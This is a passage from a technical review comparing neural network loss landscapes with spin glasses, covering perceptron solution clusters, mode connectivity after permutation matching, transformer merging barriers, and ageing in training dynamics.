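The width of these clusters matters for premise 4. In the original model, two solutions in one cluster can differ in 95% of their weights if $\alpha$ is small enough. Their overlap is then −0.9, and they give opposite labels to about 86% of new random inputs. Two solutions in the same state can therefore disagree far more often than by chance. These solutions are extreme members of the cluster, so two runs of an algorithm need not produce solutions this far apart.

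Abbe and colleagues add that, at small enough $\alpha$, their methods could show that all the solutions found by algorithms of this type belong to a single cluster. They leave open whether other algorithms reach the same cluster. If other algorithms do, premise 2 would fail in a model that has exponentially many isolated states.

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, call an algorithm stable if a slight random change to the training inputs moves its output only a short distance compared with the size of the whole space. They proved that a stable algorithm for the original perceptron finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. If a stable algorithm finds some solution with probability approaching 1, its chance of returning an isolated one approaches zero. Combined with Gong and Li's theorem, this means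 that reliable stable algorithms almost always find atypical solutions, so counting states does not predict where training ends.

### The overlap gap property

Rare clusters also do not fully explain when algorithms fail. Abbe and colleagues proved that the symmetric model has clusters with diameters proportional to $N$ at every $\alpha$ below its capacity, including values where no known efficient algorithm works.

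Another feature of the solutions, the overlap gap property, can give a rigorous barrier to stable algorithms. A problem has this property if no two solutions have an overlap within some intermediate range, so every pair is either close together or far apart. A stable algorithm's output moves only a short distance when the training set changes slightly. If one random training set is gradually changed into an unrelated one and the algorithm is run at each step, the first and last outputs are far apart, so at some step the overlap with the first output must fall within that range. If the gap also applies to pairs of solutions from different training sets in the sequence, the algorithm must have failed to find a solution for at least one of them.

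*Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of this property for groups of $m$ solutions to prove that, for small $\kappa$, stable algorithms fail once $\alpha$ exceeds a constant times $\kappa^2\log_2(1/\kappa)$. The best known algorithm works up to a constant times $\kappa^2$. At $\kappa=0.01$, ignoring the constants, these limits are about 0.0007 and 0.0001, whereas solutions exist up to $\alpha\approx0.14$. Stable algorithms therefore cannot reliably find a solution for most values of $\alpha$ at which solutions exist.

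Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, looks instead for what makes the problem easy. He counts chains of solutions in which each solution is very close to the next. In his approximate calculation for the symmetric model, such chains exist only below a certain $\alpha$, and he proposes that local algorithms can train the perceptron there. On this account, whether training succeeds depends on these chains, not on the number of solutions.

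### More values and more weights

*Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) reports that weights with a few discrete values, like weights with two, have isolated typical solutions alongside rare dense regions. In the spherical perceptron, whose weights are continuous, the solutions instead form one connected set as long as the perceptron has to classify every example correctly. If it is allowed to miss by a fixed amount, called a negative margin, the set is no longer convex and can split into separate pieces.

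Adding weights does not remove the isolated solutions from a binary model. In *Learning through atypical phase transitions in overparameterized neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2022), a teacher labels inputs of $D$ numbers. A fixed random layer turns each input into $N$ features, and a student learns one binary weight per feature. The teacher and the number of examples stay the same as $N$ grows.

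Zero-error solutions first appear at the interpolation point, but they are isolated or belong to very small groups. Wide, dense regions of solutions appear suddenly at a larger $N$. Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues call this the local entropy transition. They tested four algorithms, including a version of stochastic gradient descent for binary weights, with $D=201$ and about 600 examples. None reached zero training error before the local entropy transition.

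Even far beyond that point, isolated solutions that generalise poorly remain exponentially more numerous than solutions in wide regions. This suggests a middle position between the two schools that Baity-Jesi and colleagues described. A large network could have many poor minima and still train easily, because training tends to end in other parts of the landscape.

### When the student matches the source of the data

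Another line of research asks what an ideal learner could infer from the data. Suppose the student has the same architecture as the teacher and knows the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn, but not the weights themselves. The posterior is the probability of each possible set of weights given the training data. Two sets of weights drawn independently from the posterior correspond to two replicas.

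*Neural networks* (2023) explains that replica symmetry is correct in this matched case because of the Nishimori condition. Given the data, the true teacher is statistically indistinguishable from a draw from the posterior. The overlap between two replicas therefore has the same distribution as the overlap between one replica and the teacher, and for large systems it concentrates on a single value.

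This rules out replica symmetry breaking, but not a large number of separate states. The binary student and teacher are matched in this way, and below 1.245 examples per weight there are exponentially many isolated solutions.

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the matched analysis to networks with several trainable layers. The layers' widths grow in proportion to the number of inputs, $d$, and the number of training examples grows as $d^2$, in proportion to the number of weights. With enough data, the best possible student recovers features of the teacher, which is called specialisation. Specialisation starts in the earlier layers and spreads to the later ones, and some units in a layer specialise before others.

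In experiments with one or two hidden layers, practical algorithms sometimes settled on worse solutions that the theory also predicts, depending partly on whether the teacher's output weights were discrete. The theory describes the posterior, not how training proceeds, so a replica-symmetric posterior doesn't guarantee that two training runs reach equivalent networks.

### From one unit to deep networks

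The proofs of isolation depend on discrete weights. If a network with real weights and continuous outputs classifies every training example correctly, and no example lies exactly on the boundary between classes, then any small enough change to its weights leaves every example correctly classified. The solution therefore cannot be an isolated point. The region of solutions around it might still be disconnected from others, but the theorems about binary weights do not prove that.

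Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, point out that the classical calculations also assume infinitely large systems and usually independent random inputs, whereas real datasets are finite and structured. They instead directly estimated how many weight settings produce each number of training errors in small binary networks on MNIST digits. Their sampling method spends about equal time at every error level. This avoids assuming random data, but it does not show which settings training would reach.

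There is also some evidence for dense clusters in multilayer networks. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues trained networks with about 10 million binary weights on MNIST and reached a test error of 1.25% with no training errors. Random walks from a trained solution again moved through a large connected region, and the starting point generalised better than solutions the walk reached later. Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues report that tests on more realistic networks are consistent with their theory. Local entropy can be estimated in such networks too, but we cannot tell from a wide region around one solution whether a run with another seed would end in the same region.

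## Symmetry and low-loss paths between trained networks

In a deep network, every solution has an enormous number of exact copies, and any count of minima includes them. Whether trained networks occupy separate states depends on which solutions remain after removing these copies, and on whether barriers separate them.

### Copies of one solution

The ReLU network that illustrated sums over paths has two hidden units. The first computes $x_1+2x_2$ and has an output weight of 2, while the second computes $-x_1+x_2$ and has an output weight of 4. Swapping the units, along with all their weights, does not change the function the network computes, because the order of the terms in a sum does not matter. A layer of 512 hidden units has $512!$ orderings, or about $10^{1166}$, and the total for a network is the product of the counts for its layers. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa,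 2022) puts the total for ResNet-50 at more than $10^{55{,}000}$.

Such copies could easily be mistaken for the states of a glass. In a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 512 units and one output, the logarithm of $512!$ divided by the number of weights is about 0.007. This ratio rises slowly as the layer widens. The copies of a single function could therefore give the loss a positive complexity, even though they all make the same prediction on every input. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, the corresponding symmetry reverses every spin and only doubles the number of states.

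A loss barrier can even lie on the straight line between the copies, although they compute the same function. For the input (3, 0), the small network and its reordered copy both output 6. Halfway along the line between their weights, both hidden units compute $1.5x_2$, so the output is 0.

A path that bends can avoid this barrier if the network has a spare hidden unit, one with an output weight of zero.

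1. Change the spare unit's input weights to match those of unit 1. The output stays the same, because the spare unit does not yet contribute to it.
2. Gradually transfer unit 1's output weight to the spare unit. The two units compute the same thing, so the output again stays the same.
3. Unit 1 is now spare. Use it in the same way to take over from unit 2, then use unit 2 to take over from the original spare unit.

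Units 1 and 2 have now swapped places without changing the function or the loss. The copies belong to the same state, even though the straight line between them crosses a barrier.

### Rescaling and flat directions

ReLU networks also have a continuous symmetry. Multiplying a hidden unit's input weights by any positive factor, such as 10, and dividing its output weight by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. Each solution therefore lies on a curve of equivalent solutions, and two solutions on that curve can be far apart in weight space with no loss barrier between them.

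Overparameterised networks have many more flat directions, and not all of them are symmetries. If a network with $N$ weights and a single output must match $P$ training labels exactly, the labels impose $P$ equations, which in general leave a set of solutions with $N-P$ dimensions. A network with 542,300 weights trained on 60,000 images would have about 482,300 flat directions at each exact fit. Some only rescale units, but others change the network's outputs on inputs outside the training set, as moving along the line of minima does in the two-feature model.

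Reordering hidden units can connect minima from separate sets, even in a linear network. With one hidden unit, such a network outputs $w_2w_1x$. If the target output is $x$, the minima satisfy $w_1w_2=1$ and form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. In larger linear networks with invertible weight matrices, the sign of a determinant separates the minima in a similar way, but swapping two hidden units reverses that sign. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that any two minima of such a network become connected after a suitable reordering.

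### What would count as a barrier

In a glass, the energy barriers between states grow with the size of the system, $N$. In the spherical model with $p=3$, for example, any path from the lowest minimum to another must cross a barrier of at least about $0.004N$. A network's loss is usually an average over examples, so the quantity comparable to a glass's energy is that average multiplied by the number of examples. If the dataset grows in proportion to the number of weights, a barrier proportional to $N$ corresponds to a rise in average loss that does not shrink towards zero as the network grows.

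The relevant barrier between two solutions is the lowest one among all the paths that connect them, so an experiment that finds one path gives only an upper limit on the barrier's height.

### Curved paths

Two groups independently found low-loss paths between trained networks in 2018. The method of Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, starts with two trained networks, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and a movable point $\theta$ between them. The path runs straight from $w_1$ to $\theta$ and then straight on to $w_2$. Let $\phi_\theta(t)$ be the point on this path at time $t$, from $t=0$ at one end to $t=1$ at the other. The method keeps both ends fixed and trains $\theta$ to minimise

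$$\ell(\theta)=\mathbb E_{t}\bigl[L(\phi_\theta(t))\bigr],$$

the average loss along the path. Each step of training picks a random $t$, computes the slope of the loss at that point and moves $\theta$ accordingly.

For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from different initial weights, a path with one bend was enough to keep training loss and test error nearly constant. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, however, test error on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Draxler and colleagues found similar paths in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), using a method chemists had developed to find the easiest route between two arrangements of atoms.

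Low-loss paths between trained networks are not rare. Garipov and colleagues searched twice between the same two VGG-16 networks and found two different paths, whose bends were 29.6 units apart, compared with 50 between the networks. They also found paths consistently in networks of different sizes, and the paths became straighter as the number of weights increased. A spin glass whose barriers grow with its size would give no reason to expect this.

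*Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a proof by Nguyen that, under mild assumptions, all the weight settings below any given loss form a connected set in a class of overparameterised networks. In these networks, a path can therefore join any two solutions without its loss exceeding that of the worse one, so premise 1 fails. Other networks may still have barriers. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calculates one for a model that can get stuck in a phase whose weights have too low a rank, meaning that they use too few independent directions. The loss rises by about 0.003 along even the lowest path to the better phase. This barrier separates a poor solution from a good one, whereas premise 1 requires barriers between exponentially many good ones.

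### Straight paths after matching units

In 2021 Entezari and colleagues proposed that the loss barriers on straight lines between trained networks come mainly from the arbitrary order of the units. They conjectured that the units in most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent can be reordered so that the straight line between any two of these networks has no barrier. They had found that barriers between reordered copies of one network were distributed much like barriers between independently trained networks.

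Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to search for the right order. Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the training data. Weight matching uses no data and searches for the order of network B's units that maximises the sum of products of corresponding weights in A and B. For the small network and its reordered copy, this sum is 18 before matching and 27 after it. The third method starts from such a match and uses the loss at the midpoint to improve it, which takes far more computing time.

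Finding the best match is NP-hard when there are several hidden layers, because reordering one layer changes the best order for its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore match one layer at a time with the others fixed, and repeat until nothing improves. This usually takes seconds or minutes.

All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it between wide ResNets but not between those of standard width. On ImageNet, the barrier between ResNet-50 networks fell by 67%. Matching also failed early in training. According to *BUMP* (2026), the first successes required layer normalisation, which keeps the signals in each layer at a standard size, and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Keller Jordan and colleagues later extended the results to networks with other forms of normalisation or none.

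That extension also showed that averaging the weights of two imperfectly matched units can produce a unit whose output varies too little from input to input. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that this loss of variation can persist after matching, and that Jordan and colleagues proposed rescaling the signals to restore the variation. Part of a measured barrier may therefore come from reduced variation in the averaged network rather than from the two solutions being separate.

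Ainsworth and colleagues found that barriers disappear in very wide networks, but they widened the networks without enlarging the dataset, so the number of examples per weight fell. Physicists increase the numbers of weights and examples together, keeping the ratio fixed. A perceptron also becomes easier to train with fewer examples per weight, so the finding is suggestive but does not rule out barriers at a fixed ratio.

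The failures are also hard to interpret, because there are too many orderings for any search to rule them all out. Ainsworth and colleagues did construct a pair of good solutions that no reordering can connect by a low-loss straight line, but training had not found these solutions. If matching works for trained networks but not for all good solutions, the reason must be partly which solutions gradient descent reaches. That would count against premise 2, that runs end in separate states, even if the landscape has other states that training rarely reaches.

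### Two networks or many

Most of this evidence concerns pairs of networks. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) distinguish a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that any two networks can be matched by reordering neurons, but network B may need one order to match A and another to match C. The strong claim is that each network has a single order that connects it to all the others, as if the trained networks lay in one bowl.

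They tested the strong claim with three networks, A, B and C. They matched A and B separately to C, then measured the barrier between A and B. This barrier was much higher than when they matched A directly to B, though it shrank as the networks widened. Directly matching two VGG-16 networks reduced the barrier in classification error on CIFAR-10 from about 70 percentage points to between 3 and 8. The same reordering also worked for earlier stages of the two training runs.

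The difference matters to engineers who want to average many networks. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) criticises a method that matches each network to the mean of the others, because that mean may have a high loss, and proposes merging networks in pairs instead. For counting states, however, the weak claim is almost enough, because the strong claim concerns the shape of the low-loss region rather than whether it is connected. If reordered versions of B and C each have a low-loss straight path to A, then the path from B to C through A also has low loss, even if the straight line between B and C does not.

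### Transformers

Transformers, the design behind current language models, have symmetries beyond the reordering of units. A transformer passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its result to the list. Rotating this list leaves the network's function unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. Each attention head also multiplies pairs of weight matrices, so a change to one matrix can cancel an invertible change to the other.

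In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) included rotations in the matching and trained them to reduce the loss along the path between two networks. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) added the changes within attention heads and transformed both networks instead of one. Both methods preserve the functions that the two networks compute. The table gives the barriers in cross-entropy loss.

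| Networks | Study | No matching | Weight matching | Learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer, CIFAR-10 | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small image transformer, CIFAR-100 | Theus and colleagues | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 language model | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Large image transformer, ImageNet | Li and Shen | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
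| Pythia, 14 million weights | Li and Shen | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| Pythia, 160 million | Li and Shen | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million | Li and Shen | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Li and Shen | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

When Theus and colleagues allowed reordering but not rotation, the barrier for the small GPT-2 models was still 1.58. Most of the remaining barrier thus came from a symmetry that earlier methods had left out.

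The remaining barriers are not negligible, since a rise of 0.23 in loss lowers the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next word or word fragment by about 21%. But an imperfect search may account for part of them. Li and Shen prove that transforming both networks gives no more freedom than transforming one, yet transforming both reduced the barrier for the 160-million-weight Pythia models from 0.27 to 0.18. The improvement came from searching the same possibilities more effectively.

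The barriers show no sign of growing with size in the Pythia models, and Li and Shen report that they remain low at 6.9 billion weights. The barrier between two OLMo models, from another family, was much higher at 7 billion weights. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initial weights and the course of training may matter as well as size. They used existing public models, so their pairs are less controlled than runs that differ only in the seed. Nobody has yet shown whether the OLMo barrier would remain if the models were matched better or joined by a curved path.

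### A low-loss path is not a shared function

Matching does not remove the differences in predictions between seeds. Reordering network B to match network A leaves B's predictions unchanged, so if the two disagreed on 5% of test images before, they still do. When matching removes a barrier, it reduces the number of separate states but leaves all the variation that those states were meant to explain.

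The function can also change along a path where the loss stays low, as the two-feature model showed. Even if every network on the path has the same test error, which images the networks get wrong can change gradually from one end to the other.

Garipov and colleagues measured such a change by combining the predictions of the network at one end of a path with those of a second network on the same path. Combining two identical networks would not reduce the error, but the combined error began to fall when the second network was about a tenth of the way along. From about 40% of the way, the combination was as accurate as one made from the two ends. Networks within one connected region can therefore complement each other as well as two independently trained networks do, which is direct evidence against premise 4.

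Two networks can work differently even when the midpoint of the straight line between them performs well. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) studies merged networks in which the computations of the two originals run almost independently. Such a network can perform well because neither computation interferes with the other.

### Separate regions in fine-tuned language models

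The best opposing evidence comes from networks that share much of their training. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths usually appear either after matching or between networks that share the early part of their training. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues found that many models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network do not connect easily, although their shared training suggests they should.

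"Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies" examines 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. It measures the convexity gap for each pair of models, which is the highest loss barrier on any stretch of the straight line between their weights. Grouping models with small gaps produced two clusters. Models in the larger cluster took account of sentence structure, though sometimes through crude shortcuts. Those in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Although the clusters were based on the loss on ordinary held-out data, they predicted accuracy on the HANS sentence pairs. The sharpness of each minimum did not predict this accuracy.

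On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, the models also formed clusters that matched their performance on a stress test. Juneja and colleagues followed these models as fine-tuning continued. Some near the edge of the poorly generalising cluster drifted towards the other cluster, but those near the middle of either cluster moved closer to its centre, so longer training would not have brought all the runs together.

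The arbitrary order of units is probably not the cause of these barriers. When Juneja and colleagues applied weight matching within the attention heads, it found no better order for the units, as one might expect for networks with a shared starting point. But they did not rule out that some other reordering would remove the barriers, or that a curved low-loss path connects the clusters.

These results support premise 3 and part of premise 4, since models in different clusters generalise differently. They fit a landscape with a few broad regions better than one with exponentially many states. Behaviour also varies within the clusters. Models near a boundary behave a little like those in the neighbouring cluster. The loss on HANS fell markedly along the lines between poorly generalising models, so their region contains networks with lower loss on HANS than those that fine-tuning found.

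### The space around a solution

Paths explore only a thin slice of the landscape. Local entropy, which counts solutions at a given distance from a reference solution, describes the surrounding volume. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, estimate a version of it for networks with real weights. For a network with $N$ weights, they calculate

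$$\phi(r)=\frac1N\ln\bigl\langle e^{-100\,L(w)}\bigr\rangle_r ,$$

where the average covers all directions at a distance of $r\sqrt N$ from a trained solution, and $L$ includes a small penalty on large weights. Few random directions have a low loss, so they use a sampling method that gradually concentrates on those that do.

Bae and Jeong varied how thoroughly the two classes in a dataset were mixed. In one experiment, they kept 512 points in place on a plane and swapped labels between them, which turned a fine patchwork into large regions of one label while keeping the two labels about equally common. They measured the mixing by how often a point's nearest neighbours had the other label. For each dataset, they trained ten small networks that classified every point correctly.

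When the labels were more mixed, the volume of good solutions shrank faster close to the trained network. Further out, it shrank at about the same slow rate for all datasets. At $r=1$, the sampled low-loss networks classified about 93% of the training points correctly when the labels formed large regions, but 60% when the labels were most mixed. Pairs of handwritten digits showed a similar but weaker pattern, with 98% for 0 and 1 and 89% for the more similar 4 and 9.

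The networks had only about 2,500 weights. The results average over seeds, so they describe the typical surroundings of a solution rather than differences between runs. When Bae and Jeong randomised the labels of the digit images, the volume shrank sharply near the solution and then grew again over a range of distances. This did not happen for any of the natural digit pairs they tested. Theorems about random labels or random couplings may therefore describe a landscape that natural data do not produce.

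## Training compared with the dynamics of a cooled glass

Low-loss paths show which solutions are connected, but not how a training run moves among them. Premise 2 requires separate runs to settle into separate states, as a glass might after sudden cooling. Physicists have standard ways to measure how a glass settles, and two groups have applied them to neural networks.

### After the quench

Physicists often model a quench with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent plus random kicks that get stronger with temperature. The system starts in a random configuration, and the kicks are weak from then on. At high temperature, a system usually approaches its final energy exponentially, so the excess energy halves at regular intervals. In a glass, the excess shrinks much more slowly, as a power of time or even of the logarithm of time.

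Slow relaxation does not require many minima. Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics*, solve gradient descent for the spherical model with $p=2$, which has only two minima. In a very large system, the energy per spin at a late time $t$ is about

$$e(t)=-1+\frac{3}{8t},$$

where −1 is the lowest possible value. The excess is about 0.04 at $t=10$ and still 0.004 at $t=100$, because the remaining downhill directions become flatter and flatter.

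Glasses also age, which means that they change more slowly the longer ago the quench took place. To measure ageing, physicists record the configuration at a time $t_w$ after the quench and again after a further time $t$. The mean-square displacement between the two is

$$\Delta(t_w,t_w+t)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\sigma_i(t_w)-\sigma_i(t_w+t)\bigr)^2 .$$

On the sphere this equals $2(1-C)$, where $C$ is the overlap of the system with its own earlier configuration. A displacement of 0.4 therefore means an overlap of 0.8, and a displacement of 2 means the two configurations are unrelated. Plotting $\Delta$ against $t$ gives one curve for each age $t_w$.

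| Shape of the curves | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The same for every $t_w$ | The system has stopped ageing |
| A later rise for larger $t_w$ | Ageing |
| A flat stretch followed by a second rise | Temporary trapping |
| A straight line of slope 1 on logarithmic axes | Free diffusion |

After a quench, the spherical model with $p=3$ shows both ageing and temporary trapping. Its curves rise together to a plateau, then leave it later and later as the system ages. The system takes longer to escape because it keeps passing near saddles with fewer and fewer downhill directions, not because high barriers surround it.

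As in Sagun and colleagues' runs, the energy approaches the threshold of −1.633 per spin rather than the lowest energy. In *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics*, Sellke (2023) proved that low-temperature Langevin dynamics ends up at this threshold. Above it, random kicks push the system slightly along the downhill directions of each saddle, and the slope then carries it further. This lowers the energy by more than the kicks raise it elsewhere. At the threshold, no such directions remain. Sellke also proved that, if the starting point does not depend on the couplings, the system cannot get below the threshold in any fixed time, however large $N$ is.

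### Glasses that do not trap every algorithm

Arrest at the threshold is not a property of all spin glasses. Subag (2018), in *Following the ground-states of full-RSB spherical spin glasses*, described an algorithm that starts at the centre of the sphere and moves outwards in small steps. Each step is perpendicular to the current position and follows a direction in which the energy curves downwards most steeply. If two configurations with overlap $q$ have energies with covariance $N\nu(q)$, the algorithm reaches an energy per spin of about

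$$-\int_0^1\sqrt{\nu''(q)}\,dq .$$

The formula gives the lowest energy in spherical models with full replica symmetry breaking, where overlaps fill a whole range starting at zero. For the $p=3$ model, where $\nu(q)=q^3$, it gives −1.633, which is exactly the threshold energy.

Taking several directions at each step produces a tree of paths. In the models with full replica symmetry breaking, these paths all end at nearly the lowest energy, and the overlaps between their endpoints cover the range from 0 to 1. A glass can therefore have many different near-optimal configurations without trapping the algorithm at a poor one.

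The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model has the same feature. Montanari (2018), in *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian*, gave an algorithm that gets within any chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the best energy in a number of operations proportional to $N^2$. Taking the signs of the leading eigenvector of the coupling matrix is simpler, but reaches only −0.637 per spin, compared with the optimum of −0.763. Montanari assumed full replica symmetry breaking at low temperature, which Lopatto (2026) has since proved for every temperature below the transition in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*. Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, extended the result to zero temperature with a proof that ChatGPT 5.6 generated. Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model*,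 reduced the number of operations to the order of $N^2/\varepsilon$ for large enough systems, but still assume a zero-temperature version of full replica symmetry breaking. None of these algorithms is ordinary gradient descent, so they do not show where a simple quench would stop.

In mixed models, which combine interactions among groups of different sizes, the final energy of a quench can depend on its starting temperature. Sellke describes simulations by Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi in which this happened when they started at various temperatures before switching to gradient descent without noise. Theory predicts no such dependence in pure models, where every interaction involves the same number of spins. The dependence in mixed models might be relevant to fine-tuning, which starts from a trained network rather than random weights, but it is a poor model of changing the seed, because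 different seeds correspond to different random starts at the same temperature.

Learning problems also differ from a pure glass in having a right answer. Bonnaire and colleagues describe a random landscape with a hidden signal. Gradient descent first falls to the threshold, where the minima are the most numerous and the flattest. If the signal is strong enough, typical points at the threshold gain one downhill direction towards the signal, and the energy suddenly drops again. Runs from different random starts would then head for the same good minimum, so premise 2 can fail even when exponentially many poor minima remain elsewhere.

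### Ageing that stops

In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues tested four image classifiers for glassy behaviour. One had a single hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units. The others were a fully connected network with about 90,000 weights, a convolutional network with about 60,000, and an 18-layer ResNet with about 20 million. The researchers kept the learning rate, which sets the step size, constant and in most cases continued training long after the network had classified every training image correctly.

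Training went through three stages. At first the loss barely changed, and the displacement curves did not depend on the network's age. The loss then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and the network aged as a glass does. The ageing stopped once the loss was close to zero.

Detecting this last stage requires a correction, because thermal noise at a fixed temperature has constant strength, while the noise in stochastic gradient descent changes as the weights change. Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided each displacement curve by the variance of the gradient across training examples at time $t_w$. The late curves then nearly coincided, with no plateau, as they would for a network diffusing near the bottom of its landscape. The evidence is weakest for the ResNets, the most realistic networks, because the ResNet run was too short to show this stage clearly and the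 curves for deeper ResNets coincided less well.

A $p$-spin glass with as many variables as these networks have weights would take exponentially long to get from the threshold to its lowest energies. The networks came close to zero loss in an ordinary training run, which suggests that they did not have to cross large barriers. The ageing in the second stage does not imply barriers either. The network with 10,000 hidden units also aged, and earlier theoretical work had found no barriers in similar networks when the hidden layer is wide enough.

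However, when Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut that network to 10 hidden units, its loss on CIFAR-10 levelled off above zero. Its displacement curves coincided at short times and later separated according to age, much like those of the 3-spin glass. They thought this might be a sign of trapping in poor minima, and conjectured that a phase transition separates small, glassy networks from large ones that train easily.

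### The comparison with jamming

Soft particles that repel each other only when they overlap undergo a similar transition. In a roomy container, they can all avoid overlapping, so the energy is zero and each particle can move slightly without raising it. If the container is too crowded, some particles must overlap, so the energy is positive and the packing is rigid. This is called jamming. Mario Geiger, Stefano Spigler and co-authors compared this transition with the point at which a network becomes large enough to fit its training set.

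Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, used a loss that makes the match close. For an example with label $y=\pm1$ and network output $f$, it is

$$\ell=\tfrac12\max(0,\,1-yf)^2 .$$

If the label is +1 and the required margin is 1, an output of 0.4 falls short by 0.6 and adds 0.18 to the loss, just as a pair of overlapping particles adds to the energy. An output of 1.3 adds nothing and exerts no force on the weights. Once every example reaches the margin, the weights can move in any direction until some example falls short again. Adding weights has the same effect as giving the particles more room.

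Jamming is a better analogy than the three-spin triangle for the difference between small and large networks, because it has both a frustrated phase and a phase in which all constraints can be satisfied. It explains where the flat directions come from, but not how many separate flat regions there are.

### Ten thousand small networks

Kerr Winter and Janssen trained about ten thousand networks, many of them for more than a hundred hours of processor time. Each network had six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights. The networks learned to tell even digits from odd ones using 60,000 MNIST images, each reduced to ten numbers.

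Kerr Winter and Janssen located two transitions. Without a penalty on large weights, the final loss fell from about $10^{-2}$ to about $10^{-10}$ near 0.18 weights per image, or roughly 10,800 weights. Even above this point, runs from some starting weights did not reach zero loss. The second transition depends on a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$. When $\lambda$ was above about 0.03, the penalty dominated and every run ended with all its weights near zero. Ten runs with $\lambda=0.01$ ended at different points with a range of losses. Because their losses differed, these points were not all copies of one solution with its units reordered. This gives premise 2 some support in constrained networks, although Kerr Winter and Janssen did not search for low-loss paths between the endpoints.

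To study movement, they switched to Langevin dynamics and measured how long 10% of the weights took to move further than a small distance $\epsilon$.

| | With penalty | Too few weights to fit the data | Enough weights to fit the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units per layer | 30 | 30 | 72 |
| Penalty $\lambda$ | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Relaxation time as temperature $T$ falls | Grows as $1/T$, then levels off | Grows as $1/T$, then levels off | Keeps growing as $1/T$ |
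| Ageing at low temperature | Yes | Yes, but weaker | No |
| Plateau due to trapping | No | No | No |

In a structural glass, such as window glass, the relaxation time becomes enormous as the temperature falls towards a value above zero. None of the networks behaved this way, and free diffusion would produce growth as $1/T$. In the first two columns, the levelling off means that the slope of the loss, rather than the noise, drives the motion at low temperature. Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that these networks become trapped in basins. They propose that the plateau is missing because the basins are much wider in some directions than in others, with no typical size at which movement would pause.

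Their results differ from the plateau-like behaviour in Baity-Jesi and colleagues' network with 10 hidden units. The two studies used different architectures, losses and kinds of noise, and it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

Kerr Winter and Janssen did find one numerical agreement with glass theory. The share of weights still within $\epsilon$ of their earlier values decayed as $t^{-0.48}$, close to the $t^{-0.5}$ that a simplified theory of structural glasses predicts. However, free diffusion gives that exponent too. If each weight's displacement is Gaussian with variance $2Dt$, the share within $\epsilon$ at long times is approximately

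$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\pi D t}},$$

which also falls as $t^{-0.5}$. The ageing is better evidence of glassy behaviour, since free diffusion does not age.

Kerr Winter and Janssen did not enlarge the networks and the dataset together at a fixed ratio, because doing so would have required too much computation. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether any barriers grow with system size, as they do in a glass.

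### Where the comparison holds

A cooled glass is a reasonable model for networks that are too small to fit their data, or that a moderate penalty prevents from fitting it exactly. These networks age, and their runs can end with different losses. The glass is a poor model for large networks that reach zero loss, because they stop ageing or, in Kerr Winter and Janssen's experiments, never age at low temperature.

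Runs of these large networks can end at different weights without getting trapped. If noise continues, the weights keep drifting, so their final values depend partly on when the engineer stops the run. Without noise, the weights stop moving once they reach the flat region. Kerr Winter and Janssen's large networks then had a mean-square displacement of only about $10^{-16}$ after 100,000 steps. Where a run enters that region depends on its starting weights, as in the two-feature model.

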